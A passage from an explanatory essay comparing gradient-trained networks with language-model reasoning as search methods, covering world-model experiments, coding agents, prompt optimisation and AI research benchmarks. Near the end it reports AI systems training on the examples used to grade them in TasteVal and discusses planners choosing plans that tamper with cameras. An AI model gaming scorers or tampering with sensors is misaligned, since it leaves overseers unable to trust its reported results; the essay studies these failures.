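The Othello experiments suggest a reason. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Distinguishing two such boards does not help a network predict the next move, which is what it was trained to do. The network learned roughly what this training required. This is the problem in Ruthenis's first premise, that developers can train only for a proxy such as prediction.

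Training on games still helped the transformer learn to identify which player had more discs. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% when it started from random weights. A poor probe score therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the board.

### Reasoning models with similar data

Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force problem to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they showed each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

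Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas for the reasoning models than for the transformer, but the researchers warn that this may be because they tested the reasoning models on far fewer systems.

The prompt contained enough information to solve the problem. In the paper's printed example, the sun is at the origin. The outcome is $2.9077 \times 10^{-5}$ with the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) and $2.9093 \times 10^{-5}$ with it at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance gives 0.0212 both times. If that product is constant, the outcome follows an inverse-square rule, and its value at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), is 0.0212 divided by 656.5, or about $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$. The other known outcomes would show whether the rule holds along the rest of the path.

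All three models must have seen Newton's law in training, so they only had to think of trying it. Knowing the law and being able to reason were not enough. But this was a small test of models from the first half of 2025, and the prompt did not mention running code and asked for hundreds of numbers in a single answer. The results also aren't directly comparable with the transformer's, because it had thousands of systems to learn from and the reasoning models had ten forces.

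### Is gradient descent at fault?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the transformer's failure to its design, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so at first it treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. It has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

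Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned the bins' positions. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from its list of numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. Without reliable positions, the network could not compute distances or a force that depends on them.

In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth, the quality of the learned map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

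$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

One solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Small errors in each prediction feed into the next and grow, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

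Even so, the network had learned Kepler's method. When it could use 100 past positions, its activations predicted the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When the researchers limited it to the two latest positions, the R² for the force rose to 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

Two positions are enough because of how Newtonian motion works. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

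$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx \vec{r}_t + (\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1}) + \vec{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's movement in a straight line, and the third adds the acceleration $\vec{a}_t$ caused by the sun's pull. In the experiment's units, this pull moves a planet at distance 1 towards the sun by 0.04 in each step, and a planet at distance 2 by 0.01. A network given only two positions needs to calculate this correction, but with 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue along the curve.

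Gradient descent trained both networks, so it can find the force when the design leaves no easier way to predict. The design is therefore mostly to blame. But Liu and colleagues' problem was easier than the original. They simulated one planet around a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on distance. They also showed only that the force was present in the activations. They didn't run the inductive bias probe, which would test whether the network uses the force when it has to generalise.

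The network with the longer input also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Prediction loss alone would therefore favour Kepler's method. The force appeared because researchers who already knew that Newtonian motion depends only on the current state ruled out that method. Vafa and colleagues mention a similar case from 2023, when Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. In both cases gradient descent found the rule, but only after people had used their understanding of physics to narrow the search.

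### World-models written as programs

A language model can do some of that narrowing itself by writing its world-model as a program. The usual method is a loop:

1. Record what happens in the environment: the state, the action, the next state and any reward.
2. Have a language model write a program that predicts the next state and reward.
3. Run the program on the recorded steps and compare its predictions with what happened.
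4. Show the model some of the errors and ask it to repair the program.

A separate planner can then use the finished program to try out actions in simulation. This is meant to reduce the real experience needed, because one line of code can state a rule that a neural network would have to learn from many examples.

Tang and colleagues introduced WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, in 2024 and tried it on two simple grid worlds. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) explains that WorldCoder keeps a collection of programs and chooses which one to repair by a random draw that favours those passing more tests. Its program runs faster than a language model could predict each step, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

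Dainese and colleagues' system, GIF-MCTS, searches a tree of possible programs. At each step, a language model extends a partial program, improves one that made a wrong prediction or fixes one that crashed. They tested it on 18 environments, with ten recorded attempts of at most 100 steps for each. That is at most 1,000 steps per environment. A well-known test of sample-efficient learning allows 100,000, although its tasks are different.

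With GPT-4 Turbo, 91% of the programs' predictions were correct in environments with a fixed list of actions. Planners that used the programs scored 0.81, where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment. In environments with continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, the programs were 40% accurate and the planners scored 0.26. Dainese and colleagues also used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a neural network on the same number of attempts. The programs compared well with the network when the actions came from a fixed list, but the network did better at continuous control.

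That comparison favours the programs in one respect. The language model also received a written description detailed enough for it to work out the rules, so it used the recorded steps mainly to check its code. The network had to learn everything from the recorded steps.

The planners' scores were lower than the programs' accuracy because a program can miss the few rewards in a game and still be highly accurate. Suppose that ten of 1,000 recorded steps end the game with a reward. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to predictions of the next state, the reward and whether the game has ended. A program that misses all ten rewards and endings but gets everything else right is 99.3% accurate, but a planner using it would have no reward to plan towards. In one grid world, a program with 71% accuracy gave a planner a score of 0.31. With 50 attempts instead of ten, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a perfect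 program, and the planner scored 1.

Later systems apply the loop to harder environments. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) turn written rules and recorded games into programs for board and card games, including code that estimates cards a player can't see. WorldCoder assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, but the system in *CASSANDRA* (2026) handles chance events and uses prediction errors to decide which code to repair. *PatchWorld* (2026) builds programs from recorded text interactions without gradients. A language model proposes a program, a validator looks for faults, and small patches correct them.

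Once such a program exists, it can run without the language model. Dainese and colleagues found that their programs ran between 10,000 and a million times faster than a language model asked to predict each step. A program can therefore save more time than it took to write if a planner uses it often enough.

### Passing every test and still losing

Checking a program against recorded steps doesn't guarantee that it contains the rules that matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with a small chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' paper. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if neither side has won after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players.

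If the recordings are random games, a program without this rule can pass every test. The chance that $N$ games contain no example of a rule that decides a share $r$ of games is

$$(1-r)^N$$

For this rule, the chance is 36% with 40 games, 13% with 80 and 0.6% with 200.

To measure the harm, Aguilar Martín wrote a program that lacked only this rule and used it to plan against an opponent with the full rules. The planner won 40.4% of the time, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules. Programs that GPT-5.4-mini had written from incomplete rules did even worse, and those that passed every test won 34.5%, perhaps because they had other faults. Yet a program without the rule could be right about more than 98% of the states the planner considered.

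A reasoner that relies on average accuracy can therefore end up, much like SGD, with a model that predicts common cases well but is wrong in rare cases that matter. The reasoner may be able to correct this by working out where its program is likely to fail and checking those cases.

### Translating rules and inferring them

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, more data did not help a reasoner find a missing rule. GPT-5.4 and its mini version wrote 120 programs from the incomplete rules and up to 200 recorded games, with fresh games for each round of repairs. None of the programs included the missing rule, even though it almost certainly appeared many times in the largest runs. The full-size model never passed all the tests in those runs.

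Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had not shown the models the correct answers. With that fixed, 12 more programs still lacked the rule. In nine of them, the model had corrected every error except those at the positions where the rule applied. When the written instructions included the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules into code rather than inferring them. The incomplete instructions may have made inference harder, since a model that relies on them has reason to attribute exceptions to something other than a gap in the instructions. But leaving the instructions out didn't help. Given only recorded games, the models failed all five attempts at each of two unfamiliar games and succeeded in two of five attempts at a version of tic-tac-toe, which they probably already knew.

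Agents that can act in the environment have done better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out what each action does and what the goal is. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested coding agents on the 25 public games. Some agents had to write a program that modelled the game, and one version of these also tested the program by replaying its past actions. Others only had to keep a written description, though they could still run code.

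With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that replayed its actions completed every level in fewer than half as many actions as people playing for the first time. The agent with a written description also completed every level at the highest reasoning setting, using 41% fewer actions than people. These agents had to infer the rules, so Aguilar Martín's result is not a general limit on language models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the games, which may have been in its training data, and the public games are easier than the ones the organisers keep secret. Rodionov also did not compare the agents with networks trained on the games by gradient descent.

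Writing the rules as code didn't always help. With the older GPT-5.5, agents that kept a written description did better than agents that were required to write a program but not to test it by replay. The agent with replay tests came first in every setting of the main experiment, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Rodionov also cites an analysis of earlier agents that sometimes noticed what an action did without turning it into a correct general rule. This failure resembles the orbit network's collection of local patterns, although these agents reasoned in words.

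### Coding agents against reinforcement learning

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning with gradient training more directly. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use GPT-6 Astra to write a program that controlled a player or robot, try it out and revise it. In the main experiments, Codex could also read the environment's source code, so it had the rules from the start. In 15 of 16 tasks, it outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods that don't build a world-model.

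It also needed much less experience than DreamerV3, which trains a neural world-model by gradient descent and practises inside it. The table gives the steps each needed to reach a set level of performance:

| Task | Coding agent with source code | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 1,789 | 400,000 |
| Cross four connected rooms | 3,651 | 3,100,000 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
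| Walk on two legs | 529,773 | 2,166,667 |

The coding agent's advantage was smallest for walking, where code has to control continuous movement. On recorded data from simulated walking and running robots, most conventional methods did better on average than the coding agent, even though the agent had the source code. In one of these tasks, the agent scored 41.0 with 1% of the data, about level with the best gradient-trained method. With all the data, it scored 42.7 and the best other method scored 49.1.

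The control programs were also brittle. When the researchers changed how much of a grid the player could see, programs that had always succeeded now did so in at most 11% of attempts. The coding agent restored nearly perfect performance with one revision and no new trials. Much of the method's flexibility therefore came from the language model rather than the program it wrote.

None of these runs tests whether reasoning can discover an environment's rules, because the source code states them. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent without the source code. It then had only a description of the task, documentation for the controls and the results of its own trials:

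| Type of task | Reinforcement learning | Agent without source code | Agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles (win rate) | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Group coordination (score) | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Grid navigation (success rate) | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Landing and walking (score) | 122 | 195 | 212 |

The agent could make at most 1,600 attempts at each task. An attempt at walking lasts up to 1,600 steps, so the limit there was about 2.6 million steps, compared with 10 million for reinforcement learning. Access to the source code mattered most in the ordinary walking task, where the agent scored 296 on average with it and 236 without, and its scores varied widely without the code. In the four-room task, the agent succeeded every time with or without the code, but averaged 28.4 moves with it and 34.4 without. The code gives each inner wall exactly one opening,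 so an agent that knows this can infer walls it hasn't seen.

These results support the idea that a reasoner can learn to act well from much less experience than a network trained from scratch. They are weaker evidence that it discovered the environments' rules. The environments are well-known public benchmarks, so GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included descriptions of them and may have included their source code. The agent's reported scores also come from the trials used to choose its best program, which inflates them slightly. And the agent wrote rules for acting, which can work well even if its model of the environment is incomplete.

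In one test, the agent cannot experiment and must write its program from recordings alone. A simulated robot arm has to complete four kitchen tasks, such as moving a kettle. With a set of recordings that contains many complete demonstrations, the agent scored 60.8 without the source code, close to the best gradient-trained method's 62.5. With a second set, where complete demonstrations are scarce, the agent scored 40.9, below four of the six gradient-trained methods, the best of which scored 59.9.

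With the source code, the agent's scores rose to 84.3 and 96.2. The recordings show when the robot earns a reward but not which object the reward was for. The source code gives the exact conditions for completing each task, so the agent could sort the recorded movements by object and learn from the right ones. Without the source code, it had to rely on the recordings, as the gradient-trained methods did, and it had no advantage over the best of them.

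## When does informed search beat blind trial and error?

The comparisons between coding agents and reinforcement learning counted steps in the environment but not the thinking behind each one. A reasoner that needs a tenth as many trials can still take longer overall if it thinks for long enough before each trial. Whether reasoning is faster depends on how long the thinking takes, how long a trial takes, and how often reasoned and blind proposals work.

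### A cost rule

A search for improvements alternates between proposing a change and testing it. A proposal that works one time in 20 takes 20 attempts on average, so the expected cost of finding one improvement is

$$\frac{\text{cost of proposing} + \text{cost of testing}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

Suppose blind search uses no compute to propose changes, and one proposal in 1,000 works. A reasoner uses 10 units of compute to think about each proposal, and one in 20 works.

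| Cost of one test | Blind search, cost per improvement | Reasoning, cost per improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 200 |

When a test takes 1 unit of effort, blind search takes more than four times as much total effort as reasoning. When a test takes 0.01 units, reasoning takes 20 times as much as blind search. If $c$ is the effort spent thinking and $p$ and $q$ are the success rates of blind and reasoned proposals, reasoning takes less total effort when a test takes more than $cp/(q-p)$, which is about 0.204 here. If $q$ is no higher than $p$, the thinking is wasted however much effort a test takes.

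The rule assumes that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays the same, but real searches use up their easy improvements. If the reasoner's chance fell to one in 2,000 while blind search stayed at one in 1,000, the reasoner would use 22,000 units per improvement at the higher testing figure, compared with 1,000 for blind search.

It also assumes that tests run one after another, so their times add up. Someone with 1,000 machines can run 1,000 blind tests in the time that one test takes, so blind search may finish sooner even when it uses more computation. The rule also depends heavily on tests always giving the right answer.

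Finally, the rule treats all improvements as equally large. This matters when comparing the reasoner with SGD, which follows a gradient and so makes some progress on most steps. Suppose an SGD update takes 3 units and always helps a little, while the reasoner needs 220 units per success. To beat SGD, each success must then improve the world-model more than 73 SGD updates would.

### Reflection against reinforcement learning

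Reinforcement learning gives SGD much less guidance than predicting text does. In GRPO, a widely used method, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. A long attempt may contain hundreds of decisions, but its score is a single number that doesn't show which decision went wrong.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tested an alternative in which a language model reads its failed attempts and rewrites its own instructions. The model's weights stay fixed and only the prompts change. The method works like this:

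1. Set aside some of the training examples for choosing between prompts, and score the starting prompt on each of them.
2. Pick a prompt to improve. The candidates are prompts that have the best score so far on at least one example, and those that lead on more examples are more likely to be picked.
3. Run that prompt on a few other examples. Record the reasoning, any use of tools, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
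4. Show these records to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Try the new prompt on the same few examples. If it does no better, discard it. If it does better, score it on all the examples from step 1 and add it to the collection.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score.

One task required two rounds of document searches to answer a question. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The rewritten prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

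Agrawal and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on six tasks, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (complete attempts) for each task:

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
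| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average was 6 percentage points higher than GRPO's. The paper's best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer rollouts, comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO ended below its starting score on that task, so the figure compares GEPA with a method that had learned nothing useful. Over the full budgets, GEPA still used about six times fewer rollouts on average.

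GRPO did clearly better on competition mathematics, probably because better instructions help more when a model misunderstands what a task requires than when it lacks the skill.

GEPA could also use error messages and comments from the evaluator, while GRPO received only scores. Part of GEPA's advantage therefore comes from reasoning about this extra feedback, and that part disappears when the environment returns only a number.

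GEPA also combines deliberation with trial and error. It keeps a varied population of prompts and chooses among them partly at random, as an evolutionary method would. When Agrawal and colleagues made it always try to improve the current best prompt, the average gain on four of the tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. In one such run, the search found a better prompt on its first attempt, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it. GEPA reasons about every proposal, but it used most of its rollouts to score candidates. It needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

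### What the reflection contributes

A language model might write a better prompt just by trying again, without learning anything from the failures. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested this by varying what the model could read before it rewrote the prompt. They used a search modelled on GEPA, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights and five sets of questions. These are six of their nine versions:

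| What the model read | How the search chose between new prompts | Average gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only failures | Tested each on three examples | 8.0 points |
| Failures and successes in similar numbers | Tested each on three examples | 7.5 |
| Whatever mix occurred | Tested each on three examples | 3.6 |
| No examples | Tested each on three examples | 4.5 |
| Whatever mix occurred | Asked a language model to choose, then tested its choice | 2.2 |
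| No examples | Took the first one | 1.4 |

Reading only failures seems to help most on average, mainly because of one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four sets, the failures-only version gained an average of 1.5 points, less than the 2.5 gained by the version that read no examples but tested its prompts. No version was best on every set, and Zhou and Cheng ran each version only once per set, so small differences may be due to chance.

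Testing was more dependable than reflection. When the model wrote prompts without seeing any examples, adding the small test raised the average gain from 1.4 to 4.5 points. Writing prompts this way and then testing them is informed search in a weaker sense, because the proposals draw on the model's general knowledge but not on the results of earlier attempts.

### Training a model to reflect

A reasoner can raise the chance of success in the cost rule by getting better at making proposals. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) used two copies of a 7-billion-weight model. One copy, the actor, attempts tasks in a simulated world. The other, the reflector, reads three or five of these attempts and writes new instructions for the actor, which then attempts tasks it has not seen.

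They trained the reflector with GRPO. For each set of attempts, the reflector wrote several versions of the instructions, the actor repeated the same tasks with each version, and training favoured the versions that led to more successes. They tested the reflector on types of task that were absent from its training, so that it could not succeed by memorising good instructions. It had trained on household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object, and the test included cooling one.

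When the reflectors read five attempts, the trained one did better than the untrained one on all six new types of task. On the cooling task, the actor succeeded 13.3% of the time with the original instructions, 38.8% with the untrained reflector's and 48.0% with the trained reflector's. Both reflectors' figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the score of the best of ten prompts on the same tasks used to choose it. When the reflectors read three attempts, the trained one did better on five of the six types.

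Transfer to a different simulated world was less reliable. When reflectors trained on small grid worlds were tested on the household tasks, the one that read five attempts beat the untrained model on four of the six task types, but the one that read three did worse than the untrained model on all six. Shalev and colleagues suggest that small batches provided too little reward to learn from, because sometimes none of the attempts succeeded.

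This is fairly direct evidence that training by reward can build a better inner learner, which premise 5 of Ruthenis's argument requires. But Shalev and colleagues rewarded the reflector for exactly this skill, and it started from a language model that could already reflect. Ordinary training on prediction doesn't specifically reward this skill or start from a model that can already reflect.

### Language models against classical search

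Tuning the settings of a training run is a good test of the cost rule because engineers have used automatic search for it for many years. The simplest method tries settings at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses its predictions for untested settings, and the uncertainty in them, to choose what to try next. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, samples settings from a probability distribution and gradually shifts and reshapes it towards the better ones. The last two methods are informed by past results, but they use no information about what the settings mean.

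Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared these methods with language models on a task called autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy created. The aim is to improve a language model with about 50 million weights, which trains for five minutes in each trial. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. Some could change only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code. The score is the prediction error in bits per byte, and the original settings gave about 0.991:

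| Method | What it could change | Average best error |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with help from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights | All the code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

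With only the 14 settings to change, the Qwen model did worse than random search. It made tiny changes and settled into one small area almost at once. Two other methods that relied on the same model ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, although the prompt listed earlier crashes. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of trials and TPE in 11%. The methods using the language model were evidently poor at keeping track of results, which a statistical method such as TPE does automatically.

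The language models lost even though the comparison didn't count the time they took to generate proposals. But Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning, gave the models no tools, and didn't test Claude alone on the 14 settings. Claude came close to the best classical method when it could rewrite the code, and newer models are much stronger.

The best method was a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES runs the search and a language model can replace its proposal on 30% of trials. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern that uses a lot of memory. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory, which gave a new best score. CMA-ES would have needed many trials to find either change.

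That run also gives rough values for the success rates in the cost rule. The language model's proposals set a new record in 6 of 88 trials (6.8%), compared with 18 of 187 (9.6%) for CMA-ES. Although the model's proposals succeeded slightly less often, the combination still did better than CMA-ES alone, probably because the model proposed changes that CMA-ES was unlikely to reach. When the 27-billion-weight model controlled 80% of trials, the result was worse than with CMA-ES alone.

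In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model runs the search and uses Bayesian optimisation as a tool. The model can accept the tool's suggestion, override it or change the limits of the search. Without useful background knowledge, the combination only matched the best standard Bayesian methods. It did better when the researchers described what they knew about the problem in plain language. Bayesian theory would predict this pattern, in which the advantage comes from expectations that fit the task.

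Knowledge also seems to explain the result in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026). Two language-model agents designed over 10,000 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. After 50 experiments their best accuracy score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. Most of the variation in results came from the choice of architecture, and the best random designs all used the same video-trained network that the agents had come to favour. But the agents didn't clearly benefit from learning as they went along. Drawing 50 designs at random from all those they eventually proposed gave 0.988, although that pool includes designs they found later. The evidence is weak, because the system was Li's own and another table gives the best score as only 0.9245.

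### When each test is expensive

Reinforcement learning on a language model can take hours of GPU time per trial. In *LLMZero* (2026), Fang, Zhu and colleagues had an agent examine graphs of a training run, diagnose problems and continue from a saved point with new settings. On four tasks, the agent beat random search and did 6% to 15% better than grid search, which tries a fixed list of combinations of settings. On a set of science questions, the model it trained scored 58.5%, compared with 55.8% for random search and 53.6% for the untrained model.

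The language model calls cost $48 for all four tasks together, while training took at least 4,000 GPU-hours per task. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, the calls would make up only about 0.3% of the total cost. The agent also stopped 62% of its runs early because they looked unpromising, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the GPU time.

But the agent could also change the settings during training, while random and grid search each tried eight settings and kept them fixed throughout. Some of the gain may come from that freedom rather than better judgement. A general-purpose agent with the same freedom spent 73 times as much on language model calls and did worse on all four tasks.

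### When simple methods are enough

Code evolution applies the same idea to programs. A language model rewrites promising programs, an automatic scorer tests them, and elaborate rules determine which ones to develop further. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares such systems with two much simpler methods. The first samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second generates more programs by prompting the model with a random selection of earlier ones that ran successfully.

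On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, the first method equalled or beat a leading code-evolution system on four and the second on six. The second method also beat a specialised system in six of ten machine-learning competitions. Both methods beat code evolution on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems. They also took only one to three hours per mathematical problem, instead of about ten, because they could test many programs at once.

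A language model wrote every program, so none of this was blind search. The results suggest that the search succeeds mostly because of the model's knowledge, and that clever rules for choosing which programs to develop add little.

How people set up a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. As with planetary orbits, people used their understanding of the problem to narrow or redirect the search before it began, which an inner optimiser would have to do for itself.

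Long searches can also get stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that identical runs of the same research agent on the same task level off at very different scores, and that much more computation doesn't close the gap. An agent that has committed to an idea keeps proposing variations on it, which violates the cost rule's assumption that attempts are independent. Across 13 tasks, with the same total computation, restarting from forks of earlier runs gave average scores 66% higher than one long run and 44% higher than the best of several separate runs.

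A better model of the problem may also keep a search from stalling. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compares two systems on autoresearch. An ordinary language-model loop stopped improving after about 255 runs, while a system that added model-based search reduced the error 2.4 times as much. The comparison covers only one search with each system, so the exact ratio means little.

### Choosing experiments as well as an expert

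The most careful measurement of how well AI systems choose experiments compares them with people, not with blind search. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The AI system under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments, so good programming can't make up for poor choices. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

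At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the better attempt set the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the AI system reached it in 20, the system counts as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

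Older models came close to blind search. They found one solution that worked, then mostly tried different settings for it. Newer models kept finding improvements for longer and more often combined several published methods. But none of the 540 final solutions from 18 models contained a new component, and neither did the experts' solutions.

The efficiency score counts only GPU time and leaves out thinking, as the autoresearch comparison did. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. At most $100 of that was for the GPU, so most of the cost came from the language models that designed, coded and checked the experiments. An expert's run cost $9,123, mainly in salary. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, its estimated efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18,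 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

A reasoner can also avoid running a test by predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the smallest error that random variation allows.

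All eight problems came with a fast and accurate score, which real research often lacks. On versions of four problems that hid the scoring method, two models were roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems this could be chance. They usually built their own tests instead, and the weaker model's tests often predicted its real score poorly.

### When search finds errors instead of improvements

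A search keeps whatever scores best, which may be a good solution or one that the scorer overrates. Suppose a search tests 50 programs on 100 questions each, and every program would answer 40% correctly in the long run. Luck typically shifts each score by about 5 points. The best of the 50 will score around 51% on average, which looks like an 11-point improvement even though all the programs are equally good. With 1,000 programs, the false improvement grows to about 16 points.

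Gideoni and colleagues found this effect when they used search methods to design ways of solving competition problems with a small language model. The winning designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new problems. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points, and it did better than every design the searches found. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, prompts for following instructions gained an average of 10.7 points on the examples used to choose them, but only 2.9 on new ones.

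The usual remedy for noisy results is to retest promising candidates. Gideoni and colleagues retested the top 20% on more questions, and the simplest method then found a design that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. People seem to be more careful about retesting than AI systems. In the TasteVal runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

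Repeating a test doesn't reveal errors that are the same every time. For example, a scorer may have a loophole, such as allowing a system to train on the examples used to grade it. Training on those examples was the most common violation in TasteVal, although Jaffe and Sherburn found no violations in the final submissions of the newest models.

A planner that tests plans in its own world-model faces the same problem. Suppose the model is right about 999 plans in 1,000 and wrongly predicts a perfect result for the other one. A planner that considers ten plans has a 1% chance of including one of these misjudged plans. A planner that considers 10,000 is almost certain to include one, and will choose it because no accurate prediction looks better. The world-model is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger search nearly always ends in failure. Christiano and colleagues worry about one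 example, plans that tamper with the cameras. The predicted footage looks perfect, and the prediction may even be correct.

Testing a plan in imagination takes far fewer resources than trying it in the real environment, but it only measures how well the plan works in the world-model, which may be faulty. Blind search in the real environment needs a full trial for every test, but a plan that works only in a faulty world-model fails at once. A deliberate planner can get most of both benefits by searching in imagination and then checking its most promising plans in reality, provided it can tolerate a failed check.

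### Conditions that favour each kind of search

These conditions compare deliberate proposals with methods that rely on many tests, including SGD where a slope is available:

| Condition | Deliberate search does better when | Blind or simple search does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test | Each test takes hours or real money | Tests cost far less than the thinking |
| Relevant knowledge | The reasoner already knows what tends to work | The problem is unfamiliar or the knowledge misleads |
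| Feedback | Errors come with explanations | Each attempt returns only a score |
| Slope | The score gives no direction to follow | Gradients show how to improve every weight |
| What can change | Code, designs or the problem itself | A fixed list of numerical settings |
| Running tests in parallel | Each test depends on the last | Thousands of tests can run at once |
| Record of past results | The reasoner uses a statistical tool or careful notes | The reasoner loses track and repeats mistakes |
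| Variety of proposals | The search restarts or keeps several lines of work | The reasoner keeps refining one idea |
| Accuracy of the scorer or world-model | The reasoner checks its best candidates again in reality | The reasoner trusts a flawed model that real tests would correct |

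## Can what is learned at runtime be made to last?

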